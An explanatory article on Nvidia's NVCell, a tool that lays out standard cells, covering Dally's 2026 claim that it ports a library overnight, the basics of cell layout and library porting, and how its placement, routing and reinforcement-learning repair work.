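# NVCell (reported as "NB-Cell"), Nvidia's tool for porting standard cell libraries overnight

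## What did Nvidia say its tool can do?

NVCell is a program that Nvidia, which designs graphics processors (GPUs), wrote for its own use. It lays out standard cells, the small pre-designed circuits from which engineers assemble digital chips. A standard cell may be a logic gate, which computes a simple function such as AND or OR, or a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Designers choose cells from a fixed catalogue called a standard cell library. Each library is made for one process, which is a chip factory's manufacturing technology, such as 5nm or 2nm, with its own rules for what can be drawn. When Nvidia moves to a new process, it has to port the library, which means redoing it so that the factory can make the cells with that process.

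In March 2026 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that porting the library, which holds about 2,500 to 3,000 cells, to a new process used to take eight people about ten months, or 80 person-months. He said NVCell now does the job overnight on one GPU. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on* has the fullest transcription of his remarks. In it, Dally first says that "the results are actually better than the human designs", then names cell size, power dissipation and delay as his measures and says that the program "matches or exceeds the human". The second claim is slightly weaker. It would be true if most cells came out the same as before and a few came out smaller, but the first claim would then seem somewhat overstated.

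The old figure works out to an average of a little over half a working day per cell, but cells vary widely. The simplest have a handful of transistors, while a flip-flop has dozens of connections to fit into a strip of the same height.

Dally spoke on stage with Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, held from 16 to 19 March. NVIDIA's *GTC 2026 Recommended Sessions* (2026) lists their conversation, "Advancing to AI's Next Frontier", for 4 p.m. Pacific time on 18 March. The remarks on chip design begin about 24 minutes into the video, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. News sites were still reporting the remarks a month later; *The New Frontier of Silicon Engineering* (2026), on the site Creati.ai, is dated 15 April.

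The press accounts agree on the numbers. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports the eight people, the ten months and "up to 3,000 cells", and quotes Dally on the results in nearly the same words as PC Gamer, but omits the single night and the single GPU. Dally did not name the process in any of the quoted remarks, or say how many of the cells still needed an engineer's attention after the overnight run. He said that designing a whole GPU this way is still a long way off.

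### NVCell or "NB-Cell"?

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* and Zerlo's *NVIDIA AI Revolutionizes Chip Design* both call the program "NB-Cell", which is almost certainly a mishearing of NVCell. V and B are easy to confuse in a recording, and Tom's Hardware also split the names of two other Nvidia tools, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, into "Chip Nemo" and "Bug Nemo", as someone typing from speech would.

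Nvidia calls the tool NVCell in *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021), the paper that described it, and in the slides for *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (Dally, 2023), a talk to an American defence research agency. PC Gamer, Computer Weekly and SlashGear, in *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night* (2026), also reported the name used in the 2026 conversation as "NVCell".

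In the same passage, Dally said, "I think we're up to NVCell 2 or 3 now." *TOPCELL* (2026), a study of cell design with language models, cites a paper titled "NVCell 2". Dally did not say which version does the overnight run, and Nvidia's published measurements are for particular versions, so his figures and the results in the 2021 paper may describe different versions.

### From a netlist to a layout: the NAND gate

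To judge the statement, readers need to know what laying out a cell involves. A two-input NAND gate is about the smallest cell that shows every part of the process. It has inputs A and B and an output Y, which is 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

A NAND circuit uses four transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can pass between the other two, the source and the drain. ("Gate" can also mean a logic circuit such as the NAND, but the context nearly always makes clear which is meant.) An NMOS transistor conducts when its gate is at 1, and a PMOS transistor conducts when its gate is at 0. In the NAND, two PMOS transistors in parallel connect the supply voltage, VDD, to the output, Y, so either can pull Y up to 1. Two NMOS transistors in series connect Y to ground, so Y falls to 0 only when both conduct, which happens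 when inputs A and B are both 1.

The netlist is the list of a cell's transistors and of the connections between them. For the NAND it has four lines:

| Transistor | Kind | Gate | Source | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | PMOS | A | VDD | Y |
| P2 | PMOS | B | VDD | Y |
| N1 | NMOS | A | X | Y |
| N2 | NMOS | B | GND | X |

Each name in the last three columns is a net, a set of terminals that must be electrically connected. GND is ground, and X is the point in the middle of the NMOS chain and connects to nothing outside the cell. The netlist contains no positions, so layout must supply them. Ren and colleagues divide layout into two steps, placement and routing.

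Placement means deciding where each transistor goes. The PMOS transistors occupy one row of the cell and the NMOS transistors another, and the gates run across both rows as evenly spaced vertical strips. Engineers measure a cell's width in these gate columns, or "poly columns", named after polysilicon, the traditional gate material. Height is fixed within a library, so a cell's area depends only on its width, and Ren and colleagues describe minimising width as the main objective of cell design.

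In the NAND, P1 and N1 both take A as their gate signal, so a single strip can serve the two of them, one above the other. P2 and N2 can share the strip for B in the same way. Read from left to right, a good placement looks like this:

| Row | Left end | Column 1 | Middle | Column 2 | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS | VDD | gate A (P1) | Y | gate B (P2) | VDD |
| NMOS | Y | gate A (N1) | X | gate B (N2) | GND |

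The entries between and beside the gates are the source and drain regions, areas of treated silicon that engineers call diffusion. In the middle of the PMOS row, the drains of P1 and P2 are both on net Y, so one region serves as both. Below it, one region serves as the source of N1 and the drain of N2, which are both on net X. This use of one region by two neighbouring transistors is called diffusion sharing, and it saves width. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), a paper from Nvidia, includes an example in a layout listing for a real cell. The sources of two transistors share one position in the PMOS row, on the VDD net. At the same position in the NMOS row, the source of one transistor and the drain of another share a region on the ground net.

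Flipping P2 swaps its source and drain, so its VDD side faces the Y side of P1. These two regions cannot merge, because that would tie the output permanently to the supply. The layout therefore needs a break in the diffusion, which takes up at least one more column, usually with an idle gate that keeps the regions apart. The NAND now has three gate columns instead of two, which makes every copy of the cell on the chip wider even though its logic is the same.

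The best placement is easy to see with two columns, but the number of possible placements grows quickly as pairs are added. If a cell has *n* pairs of transistors and the pairs are fixed, there are *n*! ways to order them and two orientations for each of the 2*n* transistors, which gives *n*! × 2²ⁿ placements. That is 32 for the NAND and about 3.8 trillion for a cell with ten pairs. Changing which PMOS transistor is paired with which NMOS transistor adds still more.

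A program can search this space because a placement is easy to write down. Dally showed it in his slides as three sequences, for the PMOS row, the NMOS row and the pins (the points where wires from outside reach the cell), with "NA" for an empty slot. The first two sequences for the NAND would be P1, P2 and N1, N2. One of the placement methods in the 2021 version of NVCell alters such sequences by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and accepts some that make the placement worse early on, but fewer as it proceeds. Accepting these changes keeps the search from settling on the first passable arrangement.

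The next step is routing, which means drawing the wires that connect the placed transistors. Most of it happens on the lowest metal layers, just above the silicon. The NAND needs few wires. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling*, a 2015 study, describes a NAND cell ten wiring tracks tall. It shares its power rails with the rows of cells above and below. One set of contacts ties sources and drains to the rails, and another reaches down to the gates to make the input pins. Beyond that, the placement above requires only a wire for Y, from the middle of the PMOS row to the left end of the NMOS row. Net X needs no wire because diffusion sharing has already joined its two terminals.

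The wire for Y has to get past the contact for input A without coming too close to it. A NAND has room for this, but a large cell may not. One flip-flop that Ren and colleagues use as an example is 35 columns wide, with many nets that need the same few tracks. Engineers call a placement routable if all its connections can be wired in the space available, and some placements are not. The narrowest arrangement of the transistors can therefore be unusable, and finding out may mean trying to wire it. In advanced processes, the spacing of the lower metal wires is independent of the spacing of the gate columns, so the wires don't have to line up with the gates. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* that this is meant to make routing easier.

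### When is a cell finished?

The design rules, a process's limits on shapes and spacings, define what counts as "too close". *Shifting in-DRAM* (2026), which describes a memory circuit laid out for a 22nm process, gives typical rules: minimum widths and spacings for the metal and diffusion layers, and a minimum margin of material around each via, the vertical plug that joins one layer to the next. A design rule check, or DRC, is a program's list of the places where a layout breaks these rules. Newer processes have more rules, and Ren and colleagues attribute most of the new complexity to rules that link several shapes that used to be independent of one another. Moving a wire to fix one violation can then cause another beside it.

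A layout can obey every design rule and still be the wrong circuit. If the NAND layout omits the wire for Y, it violates no spacing rule, but the cell does not work. A second check, "layout versus schematic" or LVS, catches this by working out which transistors and connections the drawn shapes form and comparing them with the netlist. A clean layout is one that passes both DRC and LVS. A cell's width matters only once its layout is clean, because otherwise the factory either cannot make the cell or would make the wrong circuit.

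NVCell fixes violations using reinforcement learning, the technique Dally named when he described the program. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward. In the 2021 version, the trained part adds short pieces of wire on the lowest metal layer and is rewarded when the number of violations falls. Dally had described this before, in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, as "a video game for fixing design rule errors in a standard cell".

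The "human designs" in Dally's comparison are harder to obtain. Nvidia's papers compare NVCell's cells with an existing industrial library that engineers laid out by hand. Of Dally's three measures, size is easy to compare by counting columns. Power and delay also depend on the length and position of the wires, so two clean NAND gates of equal width can differ in both, and comparing them requires simulation or measurement. Outsiders can rarely do this because libraries are mostly the private property of the companies that draw them. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) notes that publishing details of these libraries is mostly prohibited, and instead uses an open library for a 130nm process, many generations behind anything Nvidia would now port to.

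## What work does porting a library involve?

Chip companies keep their libraries private, so the fullest public accounts of how to make one come from universities. The most detailed account concerns ASAP7, a design kit that Arizona State University developed with the chip design company Arm in 2015 and 2016. A design kit contains what engineers need to design for one process: its design rules, mathematical models of its transistors, and the files that specify what checking programs look for. ASAP7 describes a realistic but invented 7nm process, so it could be published without revealing any factory's secrets. Vangala (2017), in *FinFET Cell Library Design and Characterization*, explains how to build a library of 136 cells for this kit. Vangala had no older library to start from. A port reuses an older library's list of cells and most of their circuits, but the rest of the work is much the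 same.

### Why not shrink the old layout?

A program cannot port a library just by scaling the old drawings, because the dimensions of a process shrink by different factors. In going from 10nm to 7nm, Vashishtha, Vangala and Clark (2017), in *ASAP7 Predictive Design Kit Development and Cell Design Technology Co-optimization*, multiplied the spacing of the gates by 0.9, of the fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current) by 0.8, and of the lowest metal wires by 0.7. A layout scaled by 0.7 to suit the wires would put the gates closer together than the process allows, while one scaled by 0.9 would waste much of the room that the finer wires offer. The 0.7 factor gave a wire spacing of 32nm, which the designers relaxed to 36nm because wires that run in two directions proved difficult at 32nm.

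The transistors change shape too. Older ones were flat, and a designer could make them almost any width. In processes below about 20nm, the FinFET replaced the flat transistor. Its gate wraps around each fin on three sides, and each transistor must have a whole number of fins. The newest processes use "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate encloses the channel completely. NVIDIA asks for experience with both FinFET and gate-all-around in its job advert for a *Senior Library Design Engineer*.

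Cheng and colleagues count six usable vertical wires in a cell seven columns wide if the wires share the spacing of the gate columns, and ten if three wires fit in the space of two columns. But a cell's wires have to line up with the chip's wiring grid, and with the finer spacing, a cell two columns wide lines up in only some of its possible positions. Designers therefore need a second layout of the same netlist, with the wires shifted sideways.

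Cells have become shorter, which leaves room for fewer horizontal wires. In *NVCell 2*, the paper on the second version of Nvidia's program, Ho, Ho and colleagues (2023) write that experienced designers are struggling to deliver libraries on time beyond 5nm, partly because of this and partly because the number of design rules is growing.

Ryzhenko, Burns and colleagues (2019) explain in *Pin Access-Driven Design Rule Clean and DFM Optimized Routing of Standard Cells* why newer rules tie several shapes together. Light with a wavelength of 193nm prints shapes under 20nm, so whether a shape prints correctly depends on what is around it. The rules may forbid certain arrangements of three or more vias, or set a minimum wire length that depends on nearby wires and vias, so an engineer can't check them by looking at one gap at a time.

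Some rules would surprise anyone used to an older process. On the fourth metal layer of ASAP7, wires must be at least 24nm wide, and their width can't be an even multiple of that minimum. A designer who wants a minimum-width wire to carry more current therefore can't double its width, but can triple it. Wires on that layer also can't bend, so any bent wire in the old layout would need a new route.

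Laying out cells by hand has become slow and has to start again with each process, but Nvidia's own slides for the NVCell 2 paper, by Ho, Ho and colleagues, describe cell layout as "mostly by hand today". Ryzhenko and colleagues, who worked at Intel, conclude that neither people nor traditional tools can handle the rules optimally. Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues, who develop a layout program called BonnCell, go further and call manual design impractical, which seems too strong given Nvidia's description. Both groups were presenting automatic tools.

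### From cell height to finished library

A port starts with the cell architecture, which is the height, number of horizontal wiring tracks and form of power rails that all the cells share. Vashishtha and colleagues compared three cell heights.

| Height in tracks | Height in nm | Fin spacings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 324 | 12 | Easy wiring and many kinds of cell, but wasteful of area |
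| 7.5 | 270 | 10 | Many kinds of cell, with acceptable wiring and density |
| 6 | 216 | 8 | Dense, but hard to wire, with fewer kinds of cell and pins that are hard to reach |

The cell height has to be a whole number of fin spacings. Fins are 27nm apart and tracks are 36nm apart, so a height of 10 fin spacings, or 270nm, equals 7.5 tracks. The designers chose this height and used the spare half track to widen the power rails.

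The choice of height affects every cell. According to a comparison by Arm (2017), going from 9 tracks to 7.5 cuts the fins available to each transistor from four to three, and the signal tracks on the lowest metal layer from 8 to 5.5. Sherazi, Chava and colleagues (2016), in *Architectural strategies in standard-cell design for the 7 nm and beyond technology*, had to add a layer of connections beneath the metal to lay out their 7.5-track cells efficiently. A company that picks a shorter cell for its new process would therefore have little use for its old layouts, even if the design rules had stayed the same.

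Next, the engineer sizes the transistors. More fins give a transistor more current, so it drives long wires faster but takes more room and power. Vangala gave the inner transistors of a flip-flop a single fin each, since they have little to drive, and this freed enough space for one of the clock wires. In another cell, Vangala enlarged a transistor from three fins to four so that it could be split evenly into two smaller ones. Placing these at the two ends of the circuit let their supply terminals merge with those of the neighbours, which removed two breaks in the diffusion. Sizing and layout are therefore hard to separate, and an engineer who can change the netlist has options that a program working from a fixed netlist lacks.

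Laying out the library means placing and routing each cell, with some requirements that the NAND example left out. Chip designers may put any cell beside any other, so a cell has to meet the design rules whatever its neighbours are. Its pins also have to be within reach of the wires above. Vashishtha and colleagues made sure that at least two tracks of the second metal layer cross each input, because an unrelated wire may occupy one of them. To save time, Vangala overlaid each new cell with a template showing every position where a wire on the lowest metal layer was sure to be legal.

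A wider layout is sometimes the better choice. Vangala could have cut a flip-flop from 20 gate columns to 18 by merging some of its inverters, but the wire that holds the stored bit would then have run alongside two clock wires, whose switching could disturb it. Vangala kept the wider version, which a comparison by width alone would rate as worse.

DRC and LVS come next, and Vangala wrote scripts to run both on the whole library at once. The engineer still has to know which failures are harmless, since every ASAP7 cell fails one check because it omits, by design, a connection to the silicon underneath. Vangala's procedure requires the entire library to pass before any further steps.

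Even a clean layout has electrical effects that its netlist omits. Each wire has some resistance, and wires that run close together have capacitance, so they store charge and take time to switch. An extraction program estimates these effects, called parasitics, from the drawn shapes and adds them to the netlist. In a five-input NAND that Vangala simulated, parasitics lengthened the delay from the slowest input by about 10% when the output rose and 7% when it fell.

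With the parasitics in hand, engineers can characterise the cell, which means simulating it to find its delay and power under all the conditions it may meet on a chip. The delay depends on how sharply the input changes and on how much the output has to drive. Vangala used five values of the first and seven of the second, so each path through a cell needed 35 measurements. The library also had to work at three "corners":

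| Corner | Transistors | Supply voltage | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slower than average | 0.63 V | 100°C |
| Typical | Average | 0.70 V | 25°C |
| Fast | Faster than average | 0.77 V | 0°C |

Each transistor came in four versions with different threshold voltages (the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on), which brought the total to 12 runs and 420 delay measurements per path. Flip-flops need more measurements because their input has to be steady for a short time before and after the clock signal. The simulator finds these times by moving the input closer to the clock signal until the output slows down by more than a set amount.

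The 12 runs took 10 to 12 hours for 136 cells. At the same rate, a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells would take roughly 8 to 11 days, although a company can divide the work among many machines. Most of this is computer time, so it lengthens the schedule more than it increases the labor.

The results go into files that chip design software can read. A LEF file gives each cell's outline, its pin positions and the areas that other wires must avoid, so placement software doesn't have to load the cell's full layout. A Liberty file gives delay, power and area, a Verilog file gives the logic, and a GDS file holds all the shapes for the factory. One open-source chip design flow needs only these four files from the ASAP7 library, according to documentation in VLSIDA's *ASU/ARM ASAP7 Predictive 7 nm FinFET PDK*. A commercial library needs more, and Nvidia's advert for a library engineer also mentions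 files on heat and on the drop in supply voltage across the chip, as well as checks on how the transistor models treat ageing.

Finally, the engineers test the library by building circuits with it. The ASAP7 group used an error-correction circuit of about 4,000 cells, which was small enough to find faults quickly, and an encryption engine of about 350,000 cells. Vangala ran such tests repeatedly, each time fixing small layout errors and regenerating the library's files. A later release improved about 50 cells, added about 70 and made minor changes to the design rules. A cell that has passed DRC and LVS can therefore still need more work, and the steps after layout must then be repeated.

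### Why are there thousands of cells?

A standard cell library has a modest number of logic functions. Most of its cells are variants that perform the same functions but let the design software trade off speed, area and power at every point on the chip.

Cells vary in drive strength. In ASAP7, the same inverter comes in many sizes, up to 13 times the basic one, and buffers, which only strengthen a signal, go up to 24 times. Flip-flops come with or without a "scan" input, through which engineers can load test data into a finished chip. A library also includes latches, which are simpler storage cells, and clock gaters, which save power by switching off the clock to idle parts of the chip.

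Threshold voltage multiplies the number of cells to port, because the library needs a version of each cell at each threshold. In ASAP7, moving from the regular threshold to the next lower one gives an NMOS transistor about 19% more current when it is on and ten times the leakage when it is off. Designers want the faster, leakier cells only where speed matters. In the encryption engine, 38% of the cells had the lowest of the four thresholds, and 24% had the highest, on paths with time to spare.

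The ASAP7 library described by Vashishtha and colleagues has about 190 cells at each of four threshold voltages, or about 760 in total. Vangala says a typical industrial library has close to 5,000 cells, and that libraries for some older processes have more than 10,000. Lu, Kunal and colleagues at Nvidia report over 10,000 for a commercial 3nm process.

Dally's figure of 2,500 to 3,000 cells is small compared with these numbers, but he may have counted the threshold versions of a cell as one. The threshold versions of an ASAP7 cell share the same metal wiring, and Vangala produced their LEF entries by changing the names. If Dally was counting layouts, and each comes in four thresholds, Nvidia's full library would have 10,000 to 12,000 cells, similar in size to the commercial one. This is a guess, since he did not say what he counted as a cell.

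A smaller library would also shorten a port, and chips may not need so many cells. Vangala cites measurements from 2000 in which a library of 20 cells gave circuits only 2% slower than a library of 400, though they were 5% larger and used 17% more power. A library of 11 cells did much worse, with 35% more area and 58% more power. Salimath and Sechen (2020), in *Optimal Standard Cell Library Composition for 7nm*, tested libraries on ASAP7 and got the best results with far fewer types of cell than industry uses. But both results come from university experiments, and a company that sells millions of chips may well accept several hundred extra cells to save a few per cent of area.

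The same reasoning helps explain why some companies draw their own cells even when the foundry that manufactures their chips offers a library. A foundry's library has to suit many customers. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that the best cell height depends on the application. A company that makes one kind of chip can choose the height for that chip alone. Another job advert, Apple's *Circuit Design Engineer*, describes people who reduce the parasitics in cell layouts and try out the library on test chips to improve power, performance and area. Ren and colleagues note that large chip companies often have dedicated library teams for this work.

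### How much of this does NVCell do?

The papers on NVCell cover the middle of the porting process. The program takes a netlist and a layout specification that defines the cell architecture, and the result is a checked layout.

| Step | In the NVCell papers? |
|---|---|
| Fix the cell architecture | No, people supply it |
| Choose transistor sizes | No, the netlist contains them |
| Lay out each cell | Yes |
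| Run DRC and LVS | Yes, with the help of a separate program |
| Extract parasitics | No |
| Characterise delay and power | No |
| Produce the files for design software | Only the layout |
| Test the library on a sample block | No |

NVCell draws a simplified layout on a grid, and a separate program called Sticks checks it against the design rules and converts it into the detailed form that a factory needs. Ren and colleagues report cell widths and the share of layouts that were free of errors, and Ho and colleagues add the total length of wire. Neither paper gives a cell's delay or power. Dally says that NVCell's cells match or beat the human ones on both, which implies that someone at Nvidia has extracted and characterised them by methods these papers don't describe.

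Nvidia also hires people for the steps that NVCell leaves out. Its advert for a library engineer covers characterising cells, setting up extraction and comparing cell architectures. A second advert, *CAD Engineer, Physical Design*, covers developing cell templates in new processes and improving how the company validates and releases its libraries.

At 21 eight-hour days a month, Dally's 80 person-months come to 1,680 working days, or about four and a half hours per cell for 3,000 cells and five and a half for 2,500. That seems quick for a flip-flop under modern design rules, but plausible as an average if many of the cells are variants of one another. If the count includes four threshold-voltage versions of each layout, there would be only 625 to 750 layouts to draw, and each would have taken between two and three days.

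In PC Gamer's transcription, Dally does not say which steps the 80 person-months include, but an earlier Nvidia blog post suggests that he meant layout. *Silicon Express Lanes*, published the week Nvidia presented NVCell at a conference, says that the program automates "the job of laying out a standard cell" and that this work typically occupies a team of ten people for months. Dally says there that engineers can now concentrate on "a few challenging cells that need to be designed by hand". If the 80 person-months cover only layout and checking, the comparison with NVCell is fair, and characterisation and testing still have to follow the overnight run. If they cover the whole port, NVCell replaces only part of that work, and the saving is smaller than Dally's figures imply.

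## How does NVCell lay out a cell, and what part does reinforcement learning play?

NVCell places a cell's transistors and then wires them, using a different search method for each step. Ren and colleagues at Nvidia described an early version in a workshop paper in December 2020. A month later, Ren and Fojtik (2021) covered the router in *Standard Cell Routing with Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm*. Ren and colleagues gave the fullest account of the whole program at the Design Automation Conference in December 2021. Later versions kept the overall design but changed parts of it, mainly to handle cells that the router could not wire.

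### Placing the transistors

Many older placement programs first decide which PMOS and NMOS transistors share a column, then put the pairs in order. Ren and colleagues point out that the two decisions depend on each other, so choosing the pairs first may rule out the best layout. NVCell uses simulated annealing to make both decisions at once.

It can do this because the PMOS and NMOS rows have separate sequences. Ho, Ho and colleagues, in *Routability-Driven Standard Cell Layout in Advanced Nodes with Lattice Graph Routability Model*, give an example with four PMOS transistors, five NMOS transistors and three pins, where a dash marks an empty slot:

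| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS | 3 | 4 | – | 1 | 2 |
| NMOS | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Pins | A | – | B | C | – |

The program has three operations for changing a placement. A swap exchanges two items. Swapping PMOS transistors 3 and 4 without changing the NMOS row gives both transistors new NMOS partners, while swapping columns 1 and 2 keeps the pairs and changes only their order. A move puts an item somewhere else in the placement. A flip exchanges a transistor's source and drain, like the flip of P2 in the NAND. The operations can also act on several neighbouring transistors together, so the program can move a chain that already shares diffusion without splitting it.

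After each change, the program scores the placement by a weighted sum, in which lower is better:

score = w₁ × cell width + w₂ × estimated wiring difficulty + w₃ × constraint violations

The second term steers the search away from narrow arrangements that no router could wire. The last term covers the process's constraints on where transistors can go.

In the standard form of simulated annealing, the program keeps every change that improves the score. It keeps a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", starts high and falls. A change that worsens the score by 2 has about a 61% chance of being kept at a temperature of 4, and about a 2% chance at 0.5. Engineers often have to find a good cooling rate by experiment. NVCell avoids the need to tune it for each cell by using the modified Lam schedule, which adjusts the temperature during the run so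 that the share of accepted changes follows a preset curve.

Ren and colleagues preferred annealing because it is easy to implement and adapts to unusual layout constraints, since a new constraint needs only another penalty in the score. They accept that other methods, such as exhaustive search and mathematical programming, also produce good placements.

### Can the router wire it?

Annealing tries too many placements to wire each one, so NVCell estimates whether a placement is routable. For each net, it draws an imaginary horizontal line from the leftmost terminal to the rightmost, then counts how many lines cross each position in the cell. The estimate is a weighted average of the highest and mean counts.

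In the NAND, the power nets connect to the rails and X needs no wire, so only Y, A and B matter. The line for Y runs from the left end of the cell to the middle, while A occupies only column 1 and B only column 2. From left to right, the line counts by column are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the maximum is 2, which any modern cell has room for. In an example from Ho and colleagues, four lines cross at the busiest position, which would nearly fill a cell with five tracks.

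The count shows whether a cell has enough tracks, but Ren and colleagues found that the router still failed on some placements that had enough. In these, at least one terminal had no free path up to M1, the lowest routing layer, so spare tracks elsewhere in the cell didn't help.

To catch such cases, they trained a neural network to predict routability. Ho and colleagues list eight input numbers for each column: the number of nets on the gate, four entries for the connections of the source and drain regions on either side, the number of M1 pins to the left and to the right, and the number of nets that cross the column. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position along the cell. It then keeps only the strongest response from each filter, a step called max pooling, so one network can handle cells of any width. Max pooling also suits the problem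 because one unreachable terminal is enough to ruin a placement.

The network sorts placements into three classes: routable, routable with design rule violations, and not routable. Ren and colleagues got their training examples from NVCell's own router. They picked 90% of the cells at random, used annealing to make 20 placements of each, and had the router try to wire them all with less computing time than usual. The short time limit sped up the work but made the predictions pessimistic, because the router failed on some placements it could have wired with more time.

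On the remaining cells, the network was right over 92% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without the share of placements in each class, which the paper omits. If nine placements in ten were routable, a program that always predicted "routable" would score 90%. The better evidence is that NVCell found successful layouts for another 9.5% of cells when it used the predictor. The predictor is much slower than counting lines, so NVCell uses it only in the last steps of the annealing.

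### Drawing the wires

Once the transistors are in place, a maze router draws the first wires. Maze routing is an old technique that joins two points on a grid by searching outward from one terminal, going around obstacles until it reaches the other, and then tracing the path back. The router connects one pair of terminals at a time, so the first pairs get direct routes, while later ones have to take detours or may be blocked entirely. NVCell connects the pairs in random order to get a different wiring each time.

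A maze router can avoid most kinds of design rule violation while routing. The exceptions are on M1, which Ren and colleagues say has the most difficult rules.

NVCell improves these first wirings with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of two "parents" into a new candidate (crossover), makes random changes (mutation) and retains the best. In NVCell, new candidates inherit pieces of wire from their parents. Ren and colleagues chose this scheme so that a good group of connections, which they call a "routing island", can pass to the next generation intact.

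Ren and colleagues print the whole procedure. It starts from the nets and their terminals, a population size K and a maximum number of generations G:

1. List every pair of terminals that needs a connection.
2. Use the maze router to make K candidate wirings, taking the pairs in random order.
3. Pick two candidates as parents, combine their wires into a new candidate and mutate it.
4. Use the maze router, again in random order, to connect any pairs that are now unconnected.
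5. Run the reinforcement learning agent on the new candidate to fix violations, and count those that remain.
6. If none remain, stop and return this wiring. Otherwise, go back to step 3 until there are K new candidates.
7. Put the old and new candidates together, keep the K fittest and begin the next generation.

The agent therefore works inside the genetic search, where it tries to fix the violations in every new candidate before the program decides which ones to keep. So a wiring with six violations that the agent can fix ranks above one with a single violation that it can't.

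Fitness depends on the number of unconnected pairs and the number of violations. A US patent examiner's report on Nvidia's application, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Reinforcement driven standard cell placement*, describes the formula as the reciprocal of a weighted sum:

fitness = 1 / (a × unconnected pairs + b × violations)

Suppose that *a* is 5 and *b* is 1. A candidate with one missing connection and three violations then has a fitness of 1/8, and a fully connected one with six violations has a fitness of 1/6, so the second is fitter. (These weights are invented.)

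The search stops at the first wiring it finds without violations, which may not be the shortest or fastest. Ren and colleagues mention that the fitness formula could also include the total routing cost or how easy the layout is to manufacture. The published stopping test checks only for violations, so the working program presumably also checks that every pair is connected.

### The agent that fixes violations

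Ren and colleagues treat fixing violations as a game on the M1 grid. At each turn, the agent receives the existing M1 wires, the positions of the violations and a mask that limits where it can add wire. It then chooses the grid point for the next piece. The agent earns a large reward when the number of violations falls, and a small penalty for every step discourages it from adding unnecessary wire. If the penalty were 0.1 per step and the reward were 10 per violation removed, clearing two violations with four pieces of wire would score 19.6, while using ten pieces would score 19.

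Adding wire can fix some violations. A wire that breaks a minimum-length rule becomes legal once it is long enough, and two pieces of the same net whose ends are too close together become legal when a third piece joins them. Because the agent can only add wire, it cannot fix two wires of different nets that run too close to each other. The genetic algorithm has to find a candidate without that conflict.

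The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The agent's network has two outputs. One, the policy, gives a probability for each possible action. The other, the value, estimates how much reward is still to come. After a batch of games, the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the estimate. The difference is the action's advantage, A. Actions that did better than expected become more likely, and those that did worse become less likely. PPO limits how far the policy can shift in one update by maximising the average of

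min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, an action that turned out well gets no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. This stops a few lucky games from changing the policy too much.

The researchers wanted one network to handle every cell in the library, even though the cells differ in width and number of nets. They again used a convolutional network, this time with filters that cover a three-by-three block of grid points.

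The researchers then trained the agent on a single cell, a flip-flop 19 gate columns wide, using one Nvidia V100 GPU. Each game began by routing the flip-flop's nets in a new random order, so one cell supplied many different wirings and violations. The trained agent also worked on every other cell they tried, including the 35-column flip-flop.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to the fact that M1 violations arise only between tracks within a certain distance of each other. Two wire ends that are too close form the same small pattern at the edge of a flip-flop as in the middle of an adder. The one training cell contained most such patterns, and the agent's filters respond to them wherever they occur. Further training on a particular cell can still improve the result.

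The same reasoning led them to use reinforcement learning only for repairs. Other researchers had built agents that draw whole wires, choosing north, south, east or west at each step. But the best route for a long wire depends on the entire cell, which makes routing harder to learn, and maze routers already find routes efficiently.

As evidence that the combination works, Ren and Fojtik report that their router wired a cell that people had considered unroutable by hand, making it 11% smaller. This is a single example, and probably a favourable one. Across the library, the 2021 version produced clean layouts for over 92% of the more than 1,000 single-row cells. That figure doesn't measure how their widths compare with those of the hand-designed library.

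### Why not write the rules as equations?

The main advantage Ren and colleagues claim for reinforcement learning is that nobody has to put the design rules into mathematical form. Much of the earlier work on automatic routing used solvers, general-purpose programs that find values satisfying a list of conditions. The conditions are logical statements in Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers and linear inequalities in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers.

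Take an invented rule that wires on neighbouring tracks must not end exactly one grid step apart. For a solver, an engineer might define a variable end(t, x), which is 1 if a wire on track t ends at position x and 0 if not. The rule for one pair of points is then

end(1, 5) + end(2, 6) ≤ 1

A cell with five tracks and 35 positions would need 272 such inequalities for this one rule. Rules that link three or four shapes need more variables and longer conditions. Ren and colleagues doubt that every rule fits these forms efficiently. They add that engineers have to rewrite the conditions by hand for each new process or cell template.

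With reinforcement learning, a checker counts the places where the finished wiring breaks the rule. That count determines the agent's reward, so the agent never needs the rule itself. This is attractive to a company that ports its library repeatedly. Ren and Fojtik call the approach more adaptable to future technologies and "potentially more scalable" than mathematical optimisation.

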